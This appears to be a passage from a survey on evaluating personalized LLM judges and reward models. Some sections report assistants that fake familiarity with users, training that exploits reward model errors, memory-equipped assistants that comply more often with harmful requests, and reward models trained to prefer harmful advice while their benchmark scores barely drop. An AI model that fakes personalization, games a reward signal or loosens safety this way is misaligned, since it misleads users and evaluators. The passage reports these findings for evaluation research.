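The study's raters were not the WildChat users, and at the second and third stages the prompts weren't the users' either. The 54.6% figure therefore doesn't measure how many responses those users would have found unhelpful. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the person receiving the response should ideally judge it.

### Responses that only pretended to know the user

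*APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, May 2026) tested whether a judge would reward a response for sounding personal. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B, a model from February 2026, 100 prompts and no information about any user. They had it answer in three ways: normally, with instructions to write as if it knew the user well, and with instructions to be warm. They also collected ordinary answers from a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The judge, gpt-oss-120b from 2025, scored each response for quality and for personalization. When scoring personalization, it had either no information about a user, a random list of attributes, or a fictional persona.

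| Response | Quality | Personalization: no user information | Personalization: random attributes | Personalization: persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
| Written as if it knew the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| Warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |
| Ordinary, smaller model | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 |

When the judge had no user information, pretending to know the user raised the personalization score from 1.90 to 8.89, even though the quality score fell. Giving the judge a profile removed most of this effect, but the score still rose by 0.61 points with random attributes and 0.97 with a persona. The smaller model also scored lower for personalization throughout, although neither model knew anything about the user, which suggests that the judge was partly scoring quality. The persona scores may be unreliable, because the scale supposedly ran from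 1 to 10 and two of the four averages are below 1.

Spohn and colleagues propose a benchmark, Arbitrary Preference Mapping (APM), in which such biases cancel out. Each simulated user has attributes that affect how they write, such as being enthusiastic or anxious. Responses have separate stylistic traits, such as being persuasive or casual. A hidden random table, C, determines which traits a user with given attributes wants or wants to avoid:

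preferences = C × attributes

score = Σ (preference for trait × judge's rating of that trait)

Enthusiastic users might want persuasive responses in one run and responses that avoid persuasion in another. If a system ignores the user and the judge rates all its responses 8 out of 10 for persuasiveness, it scores +8 in the first run and −8 in the second, averaging zero. A system that has learned what these users want might produce responses rated 9 in the first run and 2 in the second, averaging (9 − 2) / 2 = 3.5. Stereotypes don't help, because C is random and changes between runs.

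The systems learned from the scores of 4,000 simulated users, and the researchers tested them on 1,000 others. The best of the main methods predicted one style instruction from the way a user wrote. With Qwen3.5-27B, its responses scored higher than unpersonalized ones for 64% of users, excluding ties. Giving the model the correct instruction raised this to 74%, so a large part of the difficulty was working out what users wanted.

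APM is a good test of whether a system can learn a preference without relying on stereotypes, but it doesn't reward systems for using real patterns. If anxious people do tend to want gentler answers, a useful assistant should use that. The guarantee also covers only systems that ignore the user, so comparisons between personalized systems still depend on the judge recognizing each trait correctly. Because gpt-oss-120b both wrote the users' prompts and scored the responses, APM can't measure how well a judge predicts a real person's choices.

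### Predicting what real users will like

In March 2026, Balepur and colleagues reported a direct test with 21 computer science researchers. Each brought five papers and three questions to a 90-minute session with MyScholarQA. The system inferred a profile from the papers, proposed actions and wrote reports. The participants were satisfied with 73% of the outputs they judged. Their most common complaints included profiles that misused the terms of their field, actions that were too narrow and reports that were too vague. The team's earlier tests, with synthetic users and an LLM judge, had missed all nine of the most common problems.

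The researchers then tested whether LLM judges could have predicted the complaints. They matched each output that a participant disliked with two that the same participant liked, one chosen at random and one similar in style. Four off-the-shelf judges, no newer than March 2026, had to predict whether the participant was satisfied. The judges were given the context the participant had seen, a definition of the possible problem, and six examples.

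People liked two of every three outputs, so always guessing "satisfied" would be right about 67% of the time. None of the four judges did significantly better than that. Using fewer examples or removing the definitions didn't help.

This is strong evidence against replacing these users with these judges, but the judges may still have learned something. Suppose there are twice as many liked outputs as disliked ones, and a judge flags half of the disliked outputs and a quarter of the liked ones. It is right (0.5 + 2 × 0.75) / 3 = 67% of the time, the same as the simple rule, even though it flags disliked outputs at twice the rate of liked ones. Such a judge could help choose which outputs people should review. The test could also have missed modest gains. With 50 examples, the minimum the researchers required for each kind of problem, a judge would need to get nearly 80% right to beat the rule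 convincingly.

A Spotify study, *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues, 2025), had somewhat better results. It asked 47 listeners to rate podcast episodes that two systems had recommended to them. The judge, GPT-4.1, used a profile of each listener, based on 90 days of their listening. It agreed with 66% of the listeners about which system was better, compared with 51% for a simple measure of text similarity. With 47 people, the margin of error on the 66% is about 14 percentage points.

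On single episodes, the judge's ROC AUC was 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Listeners said their choices also depended on whether they knew the host, the tone of the show and how varied the list was. Some noticed that their profiles left out things like favourite hosts, so the judge's input was missing some of the reasons for their choices.

### Judges with information about one person

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) was an influential early test of personalized judges. It gave models a persona, such as a person's demographics and self-description, and asked which of two responses that person preferred. GPT-4, from 2023, performed best overall.

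| Data | GPT-4's accuracy | Share of items with certainty of at least 80 | Accuracy on those items |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (conversations with AI) | 73% | 12% | About 90% |
| OpinionQA (survey answers) | 64% | 16% | 80% |
| Empathic Conversations (reactions to news) | 59% | Under 1% | Too few to say |

Dong and colleagues blame "persona sparsity", meaning that the persona often lacks the facts that matter for the question. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, doesn't help much in predicting what they like to drink. GPT-4 reached 95% on a fourth dataset, of Reddit posts, but that task mostly tests reading comprehension, because one response openly reflected the persona and the other did not.

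Asking the model to state its certainty from 1 to 100 helped, because GPT-4 was more often right when it stated higher certainty. But accepting only its certain answers leaves 88% of the PRISM items without a judgment. How well this worked also depended on the model. GPT-3.5, also from 2023, was certain about almost all the OpinionQA items and right about only 57% of those. Of two models from 2024, Llama 3 70B was certain about most PRISM items and right about 75% of those, while Command R+ was certain about 15% and right about 89% of those.

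The researchers also gave people the same personas and questions for 300 OpinionQA items. The majority vote of three outsiders matched the real person's answer 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4 matched it 62.3% of the time. GPT-4 was about as accurate as outsiders with the same limited information, and the outsiders' low accuracy shows that they can be a poor substitute for the person.

A judge can do better if it sees the person's own past judgments. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) collected 3,109 scores from 27 experts for 307 product ideas. The experts used a shared rubric with six criteria but often disagreed, with alpha close to zero or negative on several of them. The researchers gave judges up to nine scored examples, either from the expert whose score they had to predict or from other experts in the same field.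 No example concerned the same patent as the idea being judged.

For most criteria and models, the judges matched an expert better after seeing that expert's own scores. This comparison works like a swap test, since only the source of the examples changes. The models were four versions of Qwen3 and GPT-5 mini, all from 2025. The table shows alpha between GPT-5 mini's predictions and the experts' scores:

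| Criterion | Other experts' examples | The expert's own examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| Technical validity | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Innovativeness | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Competitive advantage | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| Customer need | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Market size | 0.05 | 0.26 |

The gains are clear for customer need and market size, but even the best alpha is only 0.40, and two of the six alphas are below zero. The judge may also have learned mainly how strict each expert was. One expert gave an idea for medical records software 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. A judge given that expert's examples also scored it 2, while one given other experts' examples scored it 4.

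Hirota and colleagues provide some evidence that strictness isn't the whole explanation. They compared the ideas each expert scored above their own median with those the judge scored above its median, which removes much of the effect of strictness. The expert's own examples still gave better results on five of the six criteria, but not on innovativeness.

They also copied the rule of discarding predictions with a stated certainty below 80. It removed fewer than 1 in 300 predictions for every field and criterion, although agreement with the experts was often poor. A certainty threshold that worked for GPT-4 may therefore fail to filter out another model's unreliable predictions.

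### What separates the successes from the failures

| Study | Judges | What the judge knew about the person | Whose answers it had to match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | GPT-4 (2023) | Demographics and self-description | The person's own | 73% on PRISM, about 90% when certain |
| Fabbri and colleagues | GPT-4.1 (2025) | Profile from listening history | The person's own | 66% on the better system |
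| Hirota and colleagues | Qwen3 and GPT-5 mini (2025) | Up to nine of the expert's own scores | The expert's own | Usually better than with other experts' scores |
| Balepur and colleagues | Four models (March 2026 or earlier) | Papers the person had chosen | The person's own | No better than guessing the commoner answer |
| Zhang and colleagues | Five models (2024 to 2026) | Facts inferred from conversations | Three outsiders' average | Correlations of 0.11 to 0.38 |

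The judges did best when they had information closely related to the choice they were predicting. An expert's earlier scores for market size show how they use the scale and what they consider a large market. A researcher's papers show what they work on, but are probably much less useful for predicting how detailed a report they want. PersonaJudge also did better with a rater's own examples than with another rater's, though only by a few percentage points.

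All of these judges are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may infer more from the same information. But even a newer model can't know that a listener dislikes a particular host if nothing in the profile reflects it. The studies also differ in their tasks, people and measures, so the table doesn't show which of the five approaches is best. Hirota and colleagues offer the clearest evidence for using personal examples because they changed only whose examples the judge saw.

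### Agreement with the wrong people

Researchers often defend a judge by showing that it agrees with human raters, without asking whether those raters can judge on the user's behalf. For example, *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026) trains models for personalization and tests them on URS Bench, a 2024 collection of real people's requests to AI systems. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, received each response with a user profile and scored it from 1 to 10. The paper reports that these scores aligned closely with human ratings.

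The profiles, however, summarize anonymized posts on the social network Bluesky, and the people they describe weren't available to say whether they liked the responses. Human raters could check whether a response seemed to suit a profile. Their agreement helps validate a score for apparent personalization, but not a prediction of what the person behind the profile would choose.

Even very high agreement with outsiders would leave this question open. Suppose a judge agrees with the majority vote of outsiders on 90% of two-way choices, and that majority matches the user 63.3% of the time, as in Dong and colleagues' test. If the judge's departures from the majority are unrelated to what the user wants, it matches the user:

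0.9 × 0.633 + 0.1 × 0.367 = 60.6% of the time

Depending on which items the judge and the outsiders disagree about, the true figure could be anywhere from 53% to 73%.

Li and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to extract the profiles and write the training data as well as to judge the results, so their trained models may have learned to write in ways that this judge scores highly. In Spohn and colleagues' experiment, the same model gave higher scores to fake personalization. Li and colleagues' trained models also sometimes used a profile where it wasn't relevant. For example, one framed its answer to a question about hazardous incidents around the user's interest in *Barbie*.

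### How to validate a judge

An evaluator should collect enough labels from particular people to test a judge before using it in their place.

1. Decide which job the judge will do. For predicting choices, have the users choose between responses to their own requests, without knowing which system wrote each one. Repeat some items later to estimate the noise ceiling.

2. Divide each person's items into examples for the judge and held-out items for the test. Keep items from one conversation together so that the judge can't find the answer in a near-duplicate. Choose the prompt, the number of examples and any certainty threshold using other people's data, then fix them before the test.

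3. Compare the judge with simple alternatives on the held-out items. These should include the same judge without personal information, the majority label, the person's most frequent label and a swap test. If outsiders will also act as judges, test them against the users too.

4. Include some responses that pretend to know the user. If the judge prefers them more often than the users do, it is rewarding a style.

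5. Let the judge abstain, and report how often it does so. With GPT-4's results on PRISM, a judge that answered only when certain would decide about 120 of 1,000 comparisons and get around 12 of those wrong. People would still have to decide the other 880. Check the abstentions for each person as well, because a judge may be certain mainly about people with common tastes, and its accuracy on the remaining items would then hide the others.

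6. Check whether the judge's errors favour one system. Suppose users prefer system X to system Y on 40% of items. The judge correctly picks X on 90% of those items, but it also picks X on 40% of the items where users prefer Y. Its accuracy is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 72%, about the same as GPT-4's on PRISM. Yet it picks X on 60% of all items (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4), so it ranks the systems the wrong way round.

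7. Limit the claim to what the test covered. A reasonable claim would be: "In November 2026, this version of the judge answered 40% of held-out advice comparisons from these 60 people and matched their choices on 85% of those." This doesn't support using the judge for other people, creative writing or a later version of the model. After any such change, the evaluator should collect a new sample of the users' own labels and test the judge again.

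## Checking reward models and the people served worst

A reward model that predicts people's choices well can still lead to responses they dislike. Developers use its scores to choose among responses or to train a language model, and both uses favour responses with unusually high scores. If the reward model overrates some kind of response, such as very long ones, those responses become much more common in the output than they were in the test data. So an evaluator who has measured person-level accuracy still has to check whether the responses improve and for which people.

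### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test meant to predict how useful a reward model will be. It contains 2,830 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, each from a different person. Each post's title serves as the question, and the post also has a longer description of what the person needs. A language model had already turned each description into about five criteria, which for one question included communication with a supervisor.

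Gemini 3 Flash wrote two responses to each question. It had to follow the person's criteria in the "chosen" response and avoid them in the "rejected" one. A reward model is correct if it scores the chosen response higher.

Ma and colleagues wanted the chosen and rejected responses to be equally good in general, so they didn't take the rejected ones from a weaker model or insert errors into them, as other benchmarks often do. Five annotators scored the responses from 1 to 5, and the team regenerated those that the annotators criticized. The table shows the range of average scores across three subject areas.

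| Response | Factuality | Relevance | Helpfulness | Fit to the person's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 4.94–4.99 | 4.97–4.99 | 4.89–4.97 | 4.84–4.93 |
| Rejected | 4.55–4.72 | 4.50–4.63 | 4.30–4.55 | 1.44–1.49 |

The responses differ mostly in how well they fit the criteria, but also slightly in general quality. The rejected ones score up to 0.67 points lower on helpfulness, so a judge could sometimes find the chosen response without knowing what the person wanted. A simple classifier using only function words, such as "the" and "but", was right 61% to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues treat this as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, but it is well above the 50% expected from guessing.

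The best reward model was Gemini 3 Flash itself, which was right 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject, and 98% to 99% of the time when its prompt included the person's criteria. Ma and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle with personalization, but in the main test the models saw only the question and the two responses, with no information about the person. Their accuracy therefore shows how often a person's criteria can be guessed from the question or match what most people would want.

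A second test comes closer to measuring personalization because it adds the person's most relevant earlier posts. Putting them directly into the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the original level, when a separate model first turned the posts into predicted criteria. Among reward models fine-tuned for personalization, adding the person's history helped in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter model but only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one.

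### Do the criteria stand for the person's choice?

The criteria come from *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025). Annotators checked the criteria for 100 questions against the original descriptions and gave them an average rating of 4.9 out of 5. This is good evidence that the criteria reflect what people wrote. It doesn't show that those people would choose the response that meets the most criteria, because the annotators weren't the people who asked the questions.

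Salemi and Zamani acknowledge that people leave out some of their needs and that the person who asked is the most reliable judge. But Salemi, Killingback and Zamani (2025) say in *ExPerT* that bringing the same people back for every study is infeasible.

Even a complete list of criteria leaves out how much each one matters. LaMP-QA scores a response 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion, averages the scores and divides by 2. Suppose someone has five criteria but cares mainly about the first. A response that partly meets all five scores 0.5, while one that fully meets the first two and meets none of the others scores 0.4, although this person might well prefer it. The people who judged the rhyme also differed in how much each criterion mattered to them.

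Ma and colleagues also report that their LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B, favoured the same response as human annotators on 97.5% of pairs when the judge and annotators both used the criteria. This test is easy because one response in each pair was written to avoid the criteria. When Salemi and Zamani used the same model to compare responses from two systems that were both designed to help, it agreed with annotators on only 73% of 100 examples. The annotators in both studies were outsiders.

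To test the assumption directly, an evaluator could ask people to write a question and describe what they need, then have them choose between several ordinary responses without seeing any scores. The criteria would be a good substitute if they predicted these choices much better than a general quality score did. An easier check would use Stack Exchange, where people who ask questions can mark one answer as accepted. If accepted answers don't meet more of the criteria than the other answers, the criteria are probably missing something. This evidence would be weaker, since people can choose only among the answers they receive.

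### From a good score to a better response

Ma and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark predicts better responses. They had a small language model write 16 responses to each question and used each of six reward models to select one. Separately, they trained the small model using each reward model's scores. The LLM judge scored the resulting responses from 0 to 1 against each person's criteria. Without a reward model, the average score was 0.136.

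| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Score when selecting responses | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 71% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 69% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 67% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 67% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 66% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

Both times, the most accurate reward model gave the best results, but the least accurate came second. Training with two of the more accurate ones made the small model worse than before. The researchers had removed the usual penalty for moving far from the original model, and without it, training can more easily exploit a reward model's mistakes.

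The rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training. Ma and colleagues call accuracy on their benchmark a "faithful predictor", and it did better than two older benchmarks, whose correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. But the comparison included only six reward models, and two random rankings of six models would have a correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time, and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The benchmark's thousands of questions make each model's accuracy more precise, but the correlation is still calculated from only six models.

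Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, found a similarly weak link when reward models guided language models word by word. They measured how often the guided model scored a person's preferred response higher. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, the correlation between this measure and the reward model's own accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.31 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings).

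They also had models write titles for researchers' abstracts and compared them with the real titles. When a 3-billion-parameter language model was guided by a reward model, word overlap with the real titles was 45.1 out of 100, whether the reward model's accuracy was 85% or 66%. Without a reward model, the overlap was 44.9. Yet the 85%-accurate reward model scored the titles it had guided higher than the unguided ones 99.9% of the time. An evaluator should therefore never use the same reward model to shape responses and to grade them.

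Showing the language model relevant examples of the author's preferences, without a reward model, raised the overlap to 46.8. The tests used language models of at most 7 billion parameters. Overlap is also an imperfect measure of preference, because an author might like a title that shares few words with the original. The rejected titles came from other papers, so the reward models' accuracy partly reflected how well they matched a title to an abstract's topic.

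Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on human ratings of personalized responses, but the models' scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. The most direct check is still to show users a personalized and a generic response to their own request, without saying which is which, and ask them to choose.

### Who gains and who loses

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. All the fine-tuned reward models started from Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. The table gives results for three of the methods when trained on the most data. The "joint" method trains one model on everybody's choices while learning a separate representation of each user.

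| | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Six, simulated | Eight, simulated | Five real raters |
| Items with any disagreement | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| How often the majority label matches each user | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |
| Accuracy: one model for everyone | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Accuracy: a separate model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Accuracy: joint model | 86% | 88% | 68% |

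Personalization helped most where users disagreed most. The joint model beat the shared one by 37 percentage points on P-SOUPS, whose creators gave the users opposing tastes, but by only 4 points on TL;DR, the dataset of Reddit summaries. The simulated users never contradict themselves, so real people with equally varied tastes would be harder to predict. The joint model also needs enough data. With 1,000 training examples on P-SOUPS, it scored 55%, while separate models scored 74%.

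Dong and colleagues also published results for each Personal-LLM user. The majority label matches the preference of User 8, the minority user, only 33% of the time. Group Preference Optimization (GPO) learns to adapt to a user from a few examples.

| Accuracy (%) for user | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 83 | 82 | 82 | 78 | 86 | 73 | 58 | 35 | 72 |
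| GPO | 83 | 46 | 76 | 79 | 80 | 84 | 49 | 81 | 72 |
| Separate models | 87 | 80 | 77 | 80 | 89 | 89 | 73 | 71 | 81 |
| Joint model | 90 | 83 | 85 | 88 | 86 | 95 | 88 | 57 | 84 |

GPO and the shared model have the same average, but GPO is worse for four of the eight users and much better for user 8. The joint model has the highest average, but a separate model is 14 points better at predicting user 8. A developer who looked only at averages would choose the joint model without noticing that gap.

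For new users, GPO reached 83% accuracy with 30 preference pairs from each and 85% with 100, which matches separate models trained on the full dataset. The shared model scored 74%, and using the model of the most similar existing user scored at most 75%. GPO's results may not hold for real newcomers, because Personal-LLM can create new users by blending its existing ones, and a real person may not resemble any such blend.

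### Safety before and after

Dong and colleagues then checked whether learning people's preferences damaged a reward model's other abilities. They took a model that already did well on safety and reasoning, trained it further on each dataset, and tested it on RewardBench, an older benchmark of general quality.

| Training | Safety | Reasoning | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 92% | 84% | 96% |
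| P-SOUPS, one model for everyone | 70% | 58% | 65% |
| P-SOUPS, separate models | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| Personal-LLM, one model for everyone | 83% | 75% | 91% |
| Personal-LLM, separate models | 88% | 83% | 94% |
| TL;DR, one model for everyone | 87% | 83% | 95% |
| TL;DR, separate models | 93% | 84% | 97% |

They call the losses a "personalization tax". On P-SOUPS, separate models lost 10 points on safety and 20 on chat, but the shared model trained on the same data lost more, 22 and 31 points. The damage seems to come from the extra training rather than from personalization. An evaluator needs to compare a personalized model with both the original and the shared model, because an evaluator who used only the original would blame personalization for the whole loss.

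Personalization can also weaken safety without any training. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tested assistants that store memories of their users. In most categories, these assistants complied with harmful requests more often than the same models without memory, even when the memories were harmless. Safety fell most in assistants that retrieved detailed memories of past events and least in one that stored more abstract memories.

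A small drop in a general score can hide a serious safety problem. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), reward models trained on a narrow set of harmful examples preferred harmful advice in 86% to 97% of new pairs, but lost less than 5.5 points on a standard benchmark. The harmful training was deliberate, so the result doesn't show that ordinary users' preferences would have the same effect, but it is still a good reason to report safety separately.

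*One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a reward model fitted to one person's few judgments is easier to exploit, and suggests adding a shared safety model that filters unsafe outputs. This would apply the idea of personalizing only within shared limits. An evaluator should test the whole system with the filter on, since that is what users will receive.

### Harder to predict, or just less consistent?

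User 8's tastes are perfectly stable, so the shared model's low score is a failure of the model. The cause of a low score is harder to identify with real people, so Lowmanstone and colleagues couldn't separate unusual tastes from careless labelling in their study of 46 datasets. They did find a clear link between disagreement and error, estimated at 0.025 with a 95% interval of 0.016 to 0.033.

However, their measure of disagreement is crude. It is the average share of other raters who gave a different label, so on a 100-point scale it treats scores of 70 and 71 the same as scores of 0 and 100. Three of the 15 algorithms only predict an average, and two of these give everyone the same answer, which almost guarantees larger errors for people with unusual views. Still, the result held when the researchers left out each family of algorithms in turn.

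Repeated judgments would help distinguish unusual preferences from noise. Suppose two people each differ from the majority label on 40 of 100 preference pairs. The first would make every choice again, while the second has the same tastes as the majority but slips 40% of the time. A system that always predicts the majority label scores 60% for both. The noise ceiling is 100% for the first person, so the system has missed everything distinctive about them. The ceiling is 60% for the second, so no system could be expected to do better. If both people judged the pairs again, the first would repeat all their choices and the second about 52%.

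With ratings, an evaluator can estimate each person's noise variance from the repeats and subtract it from the system's squared error. If people with unusual views still have larger errors after this correction, their tastes are harder for the system to predict. If the difference disappears, it was caused by inconsistency in their ratings. Twenty repeats would give only a rough estimate for one person, but the overall pattern should be visible with a few hundred people.

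Collecting more labels from each person may still help, even though Lowmanstone and colleagues' study found no significant link between error and having fewer labels from a person (an estimated increase of 0.001 per standard deviation, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.003). The study compares different people rather than the same people with more and less data, and those who gave few labels may have been easier to predict for other reasons. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, more training data usually made the personalized models more accurate.

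### A report template

Suppose a company personalizes its assistant for 100 people. Everyone judges the same 120 preference pairs, which the company didn't use for training, and repeats 20 of them a week later. Each person also makes 60 blind choices between personalized and generic responses to their own requests. The generic responses come from a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences. The company could report the following invented results:

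| Result | Generic | Personalized | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person-level accuracy | 66% (63–69%) | 70% (67–73%) | 86% |
| Range for the middle half of people | 60–73% | 64–78% | 86% |
| Average accuracy for the worst-served tenth | 52% (46–58%) | 47% (41–53%) | 85% |
| People who clearly preferred these responses | 12 of 100 | 31 of 100 | – |
| Unsafe replies to 500 harmful requests | 2.9% | 3.1% on average, 9% for one user | – |

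The figures in brackets are 95% intervals. To calculate them, the company draws 100 people and 120 items at random, allowing repeats in both, and recalculates the result from the labels those people gave to those items. It repeats this several thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results. Treating all 12,000 labels as independent would give a margin of only 0.8 points for the personalized average. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, differences between people alone raise the margin to 1.96 × 12 / √100 ≈ 2.4 points. Items that are hard for everybody widen it further.

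The same people tested both models, so the company should calculate each person's gain and give an interval for the average gain, such as 4 points (2 to 6). That interval can exclude zero even though the two models' intervals for average accuracy overlap.

Some people fall in the worst-served tenth by chance. If the true accuracy were 70% for everybody, the lowest tenth on 120 items would still average about 63%. The company should use half the items to find the ten people with the lowest personalized scores, and the other half to calculate the scores it reports. Here, the noise ceiling for these ten people is almost as high as everyone else's, so they are about as consistent as the others, but both models predict them badly.

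Some researchers already look beyond the overall average. For example, *P-GenRM* (2026) reports accuracy averaged over groups of users with similar personas, so that small groups count as much as large ones. But a group's average can still be high when the system serves one of its members badly.

In the blind choices, 12 people clearly preferred the generic responses, meaning they chose them at least 38 times out of 60. Two or three people would do so by chance if nobody had a real preference. Another 57 people showed no clear preference, and the company should report this number too, since some of them may be slightly worse off.

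The safety row should also include the model's rate of unsafe replies before any training, say 2.0%. In that case, most of the increase comes from training on people's preferences, because the generic model's rate rose to 2.9%. But one user's version gave 45 unsafe replies to the 500 requests, compared with an average of about 16. The company should find out what in that user's history caused this before releasing the system, even though the average hardly changed.
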